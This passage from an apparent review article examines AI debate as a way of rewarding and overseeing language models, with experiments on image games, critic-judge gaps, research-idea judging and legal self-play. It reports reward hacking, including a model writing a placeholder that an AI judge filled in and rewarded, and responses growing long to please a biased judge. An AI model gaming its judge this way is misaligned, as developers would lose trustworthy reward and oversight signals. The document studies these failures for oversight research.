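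Arcadia Alignment argues that best-of-10 is still strong enough to be informative, because it typically moved the proposer's win rate by more than 20 points and sometimes produced reward hacking. It also describes success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for a debate game to work in training. Such success may not be necessary, however, because a critic might need a skill, such as systematically searching for counterexamples, that the starting model hardly ever shows and that only training would develop.

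### Optimizing all the way in an image game

Debate under much stronger optimization is easier to study in a game small enough to search completely. A 2026 experiment reused an image game from the original debate proposal by Irving and colleagues. The judge is a small neural network that classifies an image, such as a handwritten digit, from four of its 36 squares. There are 58,905 ways to choose the four, so a computer can score them all.

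In consultancy, the experiment's term for one-sided advice, a single player names a class and picks all four squares to support it. In debate, a proposer names a class, and a critic picks two of the four squares to try to lower the judge's confidence in it. The experimenters varied the players' strength by having them choose at random among their best options, ranging from every option, which makes the squares random, to only the best, which makes play perfect.

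The table gives the percentage of images for which the player named the right class. The random column uses the class that the judge rates highest on average over all possible sets of squares. On the adjusted images, a simple linear classifier can do no better than chance.

| Images | Random squares | Perfect consultancy | Perfect debate, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
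| Handwritten digits, adjusted | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Clothing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Clothing, adjusted | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| Animals and vehicles | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| Animals and vehicles, adjusted | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

As the consultant grew stronger, its accuracy fell on every set of images, because it found unusual combinations of squares that made the judge confident in a wrong class. Debate prevented most of this decline. But even at its best level of play, debate beat random squares by less than three points, and perfect debate did worse than random squares on three of the six sets. The critic mainly kept the proposer from exploiting the judge's mistakes and did little to help the judge see more in the image. The follow-up to the language-model experiment supports the same conclusion, since most of the benefit there also came from averaging.

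The experimenters then trained the judge on the squares that the players chose, using the true classes as labels. After the judge had learned how it was being misled, no form of debate did meaningfully better than consultancy. On the handwritten digits, consultancy reached 94.4%, while the debates reached between 88% and 94%.

Debate's advantage in this game therefore came from the judge's weaknesses. That advantage could still be valuable in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't train those weaknesses away like this. The players could only point at squares, so the game also leaves out a critic's main contribution in language, which is reasoning that the judge could not have produced alone.

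### The gap between critic and judge

Whether a critic adds such reasoning depends on how much better it is than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this without training or selecting anything. They measured how accurately a judge labels a stronger model's answers, since those labels would be the reward in training.

Their critic can agree with the proposer, so it is closer to a second examiner than to the opponent in DeepMind's setup. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer with no critic. They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ or the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

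They scored the judge by macro-F1. F1 for right answers is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), with TP, FP and FN defined as in the MCC. The same calculation gives an F1 for wrong answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 0.6 but its macro-F1 is 0.375.

The table gives debate's gain over consultancy, in hundredths of macro-F1, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer for itself instead of summarising what it had read.

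| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

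Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The other two pairs showed no gain, though a gain of up to three to five points could have gone undetected. In those two, the critic was no better than a judge that saw only the answer, and the judge checked less after reading a critique. Where debate helped, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers, the error that reward hacking exploits, fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and its rejection of right answers hardly changed.

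Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a better critic and a judge that checks, though their evidence for the critic's advantage is stronger. When they replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the better judge did better without debate. A simpler prompt for the smaller judge also reduced the advantage, to 7.3 points, again by improving consultancy.

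The evidence that judging requires checking is harder to interpret. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the data can't separate their effects. The checking rates also cover only correct verdicts, so they are weak evidence of what a judge does when the critic misleads it. In the pairs that gained, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's, as it would if the judge adopted the critic's opinion. Figures released later support that reading. The 35B Qwen judge had a recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics err more often on hard questions, which explains some of that fall but perhaps not all.

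A judge that adopts the critic's opinion does well as long as the critic says what it believes. DeepMind's critic earns reward only for rejections, so a judge that deferred to it would teach it to argue against everything. The gains Elasky and colleagues measured may therefore not carry over to a critic trained on that reward.

The difference in incentives may also explain why rebuttals rarely mattered in their experiment. The judge reached the same verdict with or without them in 94–99% of cases where debate helped. Arcadia Alignment's critics had to attack correct solutions as well, which gave the proposer false accusations to answer.

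The later figures add three pairs on maths problems, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. For one of these two, gpt-oss, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but a judge that saw only the answer scored 0.750. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and the critic only reversed that effect. Plain RLAIF usually shows the judge an answer without a separate defence, so the answer-only score is the fairer comparison. The three gains on code and grids remain under that comparison, and the critic's opening statement alone produces gains of 14 to 19 points.

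Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between critic and judge on the intended task before relying on debate for rewards. In training, one measurement would soon be out of date, because the policy being trained also plays the critic. As the policy improves and the judge stays fixed, the gap should widen. The critic would then have more to contribute, but the judge would be less able to notice when the critic is wrong.

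## Tasks without an answer key

Researchers can measure the gap between critic and judge only on tasks where they already know the right answers. They usually don't know them for advice, research plans or questions of value. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long public policy report, which is hard to give useful feedback on without understanding the science behind it.

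*When does debate help a weak judge?* compares the problem to paying an expert based on how good their answer looks to a non-expert. An answer that looks good usually is good when the job is small, but on a larger job the non-expert can inspect less of the work, so the expert gains more from being persuasive.

### Two summaries of one report

Suppose a city publishes a 300-page report on a trial of free bus travel. Bus use rose by 18%, but most of the new passengers had previously walked or cycled, and car traffic fell by only 1%. Summary A calls the trial a success because bus use rose by 18%. Summary B gives the same figure but adds that the trial hardly reduced car traffic.

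In multi-agent debate, eight copies of a model asked to summarize a text would probably write eight different summaries. Each summary would get one vote, so a random tie-break would choose the pseudo-label. Under GRPO, the average reward would then be 0.125, giving the chosen summary an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven −0.125 each, regardless of their quality.

The system could instead group the summaries by their main conclusion, much as Choi and colleagues suggest for open-ended text. If five of the eight describe the trial as a success, Summary A's conclusion becomes the target, and training reinforces the omission that most copies made. Alternatively, the copies could read all eight summaries and vote for the best. This nearly always produces a winner, but the copies are then AI judges of each other's writing, with the weaknesses of any AI judge, and they probably share the same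 preferences.

Adversarial debate starts better because a critic of Summary A can point out that it omits the traffic figures and cite the page they are on. The judge then only has to look up that page instead of reading all 300.

But a critic of Summary B can object just as truthfully that it leaves out the cost of the trial, or its effect on disabled passengers. A summary of a long report omits nearly everything in it, so the critic can always find another true objection, whereas a correct solution to a maths problem contains no real errors. The judge of a summary has to decide which omissions matter, and nothing in the report settles that. The proposer might learn to mention every topic a critic could raise, which would make the summary worse.

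Tasks without an answer key lack what Kenton and colleagues call an "objective truth anchor". They warn that without one, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one. Asking the judge which of two summaries is better avoids the need for an absolute standard, but in their maths experiment such comparisons led to reward hacking sooner.

Some parts of a summary can still be checked against the report. *SCOPE* (2026) uses this idea for self-play without debate. One copy of a model writes tasks based on documents, and another learns to complete them. A third copy, which never changes, writes a marking scheme from each document and scores the responses. For the bus report, a response might earn a point for mentioning car traffic.

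SCOPE still needed protection against reward hacking. The judge tended to favour longer responses, so the solver's responses kept growing until the designers added a length penalty. The copy that wrote the tasks also drifted towards generic ones that had nothing to do with the document, until quality checks ruled them out. A marking scheme also still depends on a judgement about what matters, which the model makes when it writes the scheme, before any debate about it.

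### A debating judge for research ideas

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) used discussion between AI judges to train a model on an open-ended task, proposing research ideas. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, received a question such as "How can the generation of novel scientific research ideas be automated and accelerated?" and proposed a method. The questions came from papers accepted at two machine learning conferences.

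Three copies of a larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, act as the judge. Two are analysts, which break the proposed idea and the published one into their main components, compare them and respond to each other. The third, an evaluator, reads the discussion and gives a reward of 1 if the ideas match in substance and 0 if they don't. The analysts don't have opposing rewards and aren't trained, so this differs from both main forms of debate training.

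The published paper serves as an answer key here, so a good idea that differs from the paper's earns nothing. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may favour ideas similar to existing work. Human ratings probably also influenced the choice of papers, since the team kept only the highest-scoring half and reviewers presumably gave the scores.

A single AI judge was easy to exploit, even when it had the published idea for comparison. In one case, the model wrote a placeholder, "... the answer part ...", instead of an idea. The judge, which had the paper's abstract, filled in the missing idea itself, found that it matched the abstract, and gave a reward of 1.

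To choose a better judge, the team tested more than 50 prompting strategies and several arrangements of agents on 177 proposed ideas. Seven experts had labelled each idea by majority vote. When a single judge accepted an idea, it was right 85% of the time. The two analysts and evaluator were right every time they accepted an idea, but they accepted only 30% of the ideas that matched.

The perfect score may overstate the final judge's reliability. If 60 of the 177 ideas matched, the judge accepted about 18, and 18 correct decisions are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. The team also used the same 177 ideas to choose between designs, which favours a design that did well on them by chance. A fixed set also can't contain tricks that the model would learn later, while training against the final judge.

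Rejecting most good ideas also slows learning. If two of eight proposed ideas match the paper and the judge accepts each of those two with probability 0.3, then in 49% of such groups no idea earns a reward and the model learns nothing from the group.

Salimi and colleagues also took 30 open questions from PhD students' own research and had human experts score each resulting idea from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had produced it. The table shows average scores for three versions of the model.

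| Quality | Untrained | Fine-tuned on published abstracts | Trained with the debating judge, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.83 | 3.11 | 3.43 |
| Feasibility | 3.29 | 2.82 | 3.13 |
| Effectiveness | 2.93 | 2.94 | 3.38 |

The trained model's ideas scored higher than the untrained model's for novelty and effectiveness, but slightly lower for feasibility. The trained model also had the advantage of generating ten ideas for each question and choosing the one it rated most novel. That selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain. When an AI scorer rated ideas for questions from one of the conferences, novelty rose from 3.77 to 4.14 with training alone, and to 4.28 with both training and selection.

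This is good evidence that training on AI verdicts can improve open-ended work in people's opinion. It is weaker evidence for debate, because the experts didn't compare this model with one trained with a single judge.

### Legal arguments with and without an opponent

Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, isolated the effect of an opponent by including a control model that had comparable training without one. In the adversarial training, a model drafts a legal argument and an earlier copy of it attacks the draft. A program checks the legal authorities that both sides cite, so neither can win by inventing a case. The reward combines citation quality, legal coverage and whether the argument survives the attack.

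An AI judge then compared arguments from the two models without knowing which was which. The model trained against an opponent won 28 comparisons, lost 29 and tied nine. In a follow-up with a stronger opponent, each side won 32 and two were ties.

These tests are too small to rule out a useful effect. Excluding ties, the 95% interval for the win rate is about 36% to 62% in the first test and 38% to 62% in the second. Small samples can also mislead. In an earlier result on 18 cases, the model trained against an opponent seemed 29% better at withstanding attacks, but the advantage disappeared with 29 cases.

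The reward was also flawed because it measured survival by how far the cited authorities overlapped with those in a model answer. A good opponent cites the law that supports the other side, which doesn't appear in the model answer, so its attacks had almost no effect on the reward, which in effect measured how many expected authorities the student cited. This flaw alone could explain why the opponent made no difference. Kim argues that the follow-up rules out a weak opponent as the explanation, but the number of valid authorities the opponent cited rose only from 56 to 62.

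Zhou and colleagues built preference pairs from debates with stronger models. They tested only knowledge and reasoning, and list other tasks as future work. In a Stanford course project on following general instructions, adding a step called debate lowered the win rate from 53% to 46%. The same kind of AI model that had ranked the training data also scored these results.

### Discussion that changes only the prompt

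In *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, Bailey (2025) had models discuss the design of carbon markets, where people disagree about both facts and priorities. Seven agents, including an environmental scientist, a macroeconomist and an advocate of indigenous rights, took up nine questions for five rounds each. Nobody told them to win or to reach agreement. Some could take notes between rounds, and some could also rewrite parts of their instructions, such as their priorities and style of argument, but the model's weights never changed.

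Afterwards, agents with the same role but different tools answered new questions, and GPT-4.1 chose the better answer. Bailey converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Agents based on Qwen3 30B were rated 1,143 without any tools, 1,136 with notes, and 1,294 with notes and the ability to rewrite their instructions. Adding web searches during the discussions raised the last figure to 1,316. With o4-mini, an OpenAI model, the agents with all the tools also came first.

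The best Qwen agents' rating of 1,316, against 1,143 for those without tools, implies that they would win about 73% of contests between the two groups. People who judged a fifth of all the contests blind agreed with GPT-4.1 80% of the time. Even if people disagreed with it on 20% of the contests between these two groups, always in favour of the agents without tools, the best agents would still win 53%. So people would probably have preferred the best agents too, though perhaps by a much smaller margin.

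It isn't clear that the other agents' arguments produced the improvement. Every agent that could rewrite its instructions also took part in discussions, so the experiment can't show what rewriting alone would have achieved. The judge gave the most weight to "knowledge depth and sophistication", which an agent can imitate by using jargon. After one round, the environmental scientist agent resolved in its private notes to avoid academic jargon and use concrete examples, yet it opened its next statement by recommending "adaptive governance frameworks that prioritize structured flexibility and place-based validation".

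### When the scorer shares the model's faults

If the AI that scores a model has the same biases as the AI that rewarded it, a model that has learned to exploit those biases will appear to have improved. This problem affects much of the evidence on open-ended tasks, including the instruction-following results of systems like DebateGPT. Salimi and colleagues used different models for the reward and the scoring, which reduces this problem. But their AI scorer, Qwen 2.5 72B, belongs to the same family as the model they trained, so their human ratings are more convincing.

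Training can also strengthen a shared bias, even one too slight to notice in a single verdict. Suppose a judge compares two equally accurate summaries and picks the more confidently written one 55% of the time. If the model starts by writing confidently half the time and each iteration multiplies the odds of doing so by 55/45, it will write confidently 88% of the time after ten iterations and 98% after 20.

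Debate could counteract this if the critic pointed out unjustified confidence. But a critic that is a copy of the same model may have the same blind spot, or may learn that confident criticism also works. *Learning from Self-Debate* warns that more coherent debaters could amplify biased arguments, overstate their confidence or help to manipulate users.

A fault in a model's writing may not appear in its judgments of writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tests this with OLMo-2, an open family of models with versions from each stage of training. Training made the models' stories more predictable. But when the same models chose the better of two stories, their preference for the more predictable one never rose by as much as one percentage point.

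That is reassuring about one fault in one family of models. But training can still amplify a bias that a judge already has, even if the judge doesn't get worse. In the same experiment, every trained judge failed a basic competence check when asked which story was more creative, though the models had passed it before this training. A developer who used these judges to reward creativity would be training on verdicts with little meaning.

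### Anchoring the judge with a small human sample

People can limit these faults by carefully assessing a small sample of outputs and using their assessments to correct the judge. A small share of human examples already helps self-training on reasoning tasks. The 177 expert-labelled ideas of Salimi and colleagues were similarly useful on a more open-ended task, because they showed how often a single judge gave undeserved rewards.

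The sample has to be large enough to reveal a bias that training would amplify. To test for the preference for confidence described above, a developer could give the judge pairs of summaries that people consider equally good. With 200 pairs, the judge's rate of choosing the confident summary has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a true rate of 55% could easily be mistaken for 50%. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, which would usually be small enough to detect the bias. The developer also has to suspect a bias to test for it.

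People would need to keep assessing new outputs as training continues. A sample collected before the model learned the placeholder trick would have contained no placeholders, so the judge would have passed the assessment. Salimi and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting ideas from several training runs.

The assessors have biases too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* studies judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, who hear either two AI advisers argue opposite sides or one adviser alone. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also examines debate as a means of supervision. The COVID-19 and climate claims are factual, so a debate can bring a judge closer to the truth. For a question of value, such as how much local consent a carbon project needs, the choice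 of assessors partly determines the answer. A majority label from seven people also doesn't show how many disagreed, which could be as many as three.

If the method uses people's assessments to correct the judge, it no longer works entirely without human feedback, because those assessments influence the reward. It may still need far less feedback than having people rate every output.

### What developers have disclosed

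Research on debate training contains no confirmed case of a developer releasing a model trained this way. Kenton and colleagues come closest with their Gemini model, but they present the work as an experiment and an early step. Developers don't have to publish their training methods, so research papers are weak evidence of what developers actually do.

According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), developers used self-play mainly to generate training data for weaker models, not to align a model directly. Elasky and colleagues note that for tasks harder to check than code and logic, training after the initial stage relies on labels from human experts, ratings from language models, or both. They don't claim their results extend to such tasks.

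Some systems use debate without updating the model's weights. One is Google's AI co-scientist, in which agents debate ideas to help researchers develop hypotheses. Better hypotheses from such a system would show that debate can improve an answer, but the underlying model would be unchanged.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review published in September 2026, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale. It says it is too early to rank debate against other ways of supervising AI agents in commercial use. The review discusses debate before a human judge. Its description is accurate for open-ended work but understates the evidence from recent training experiments on maths.
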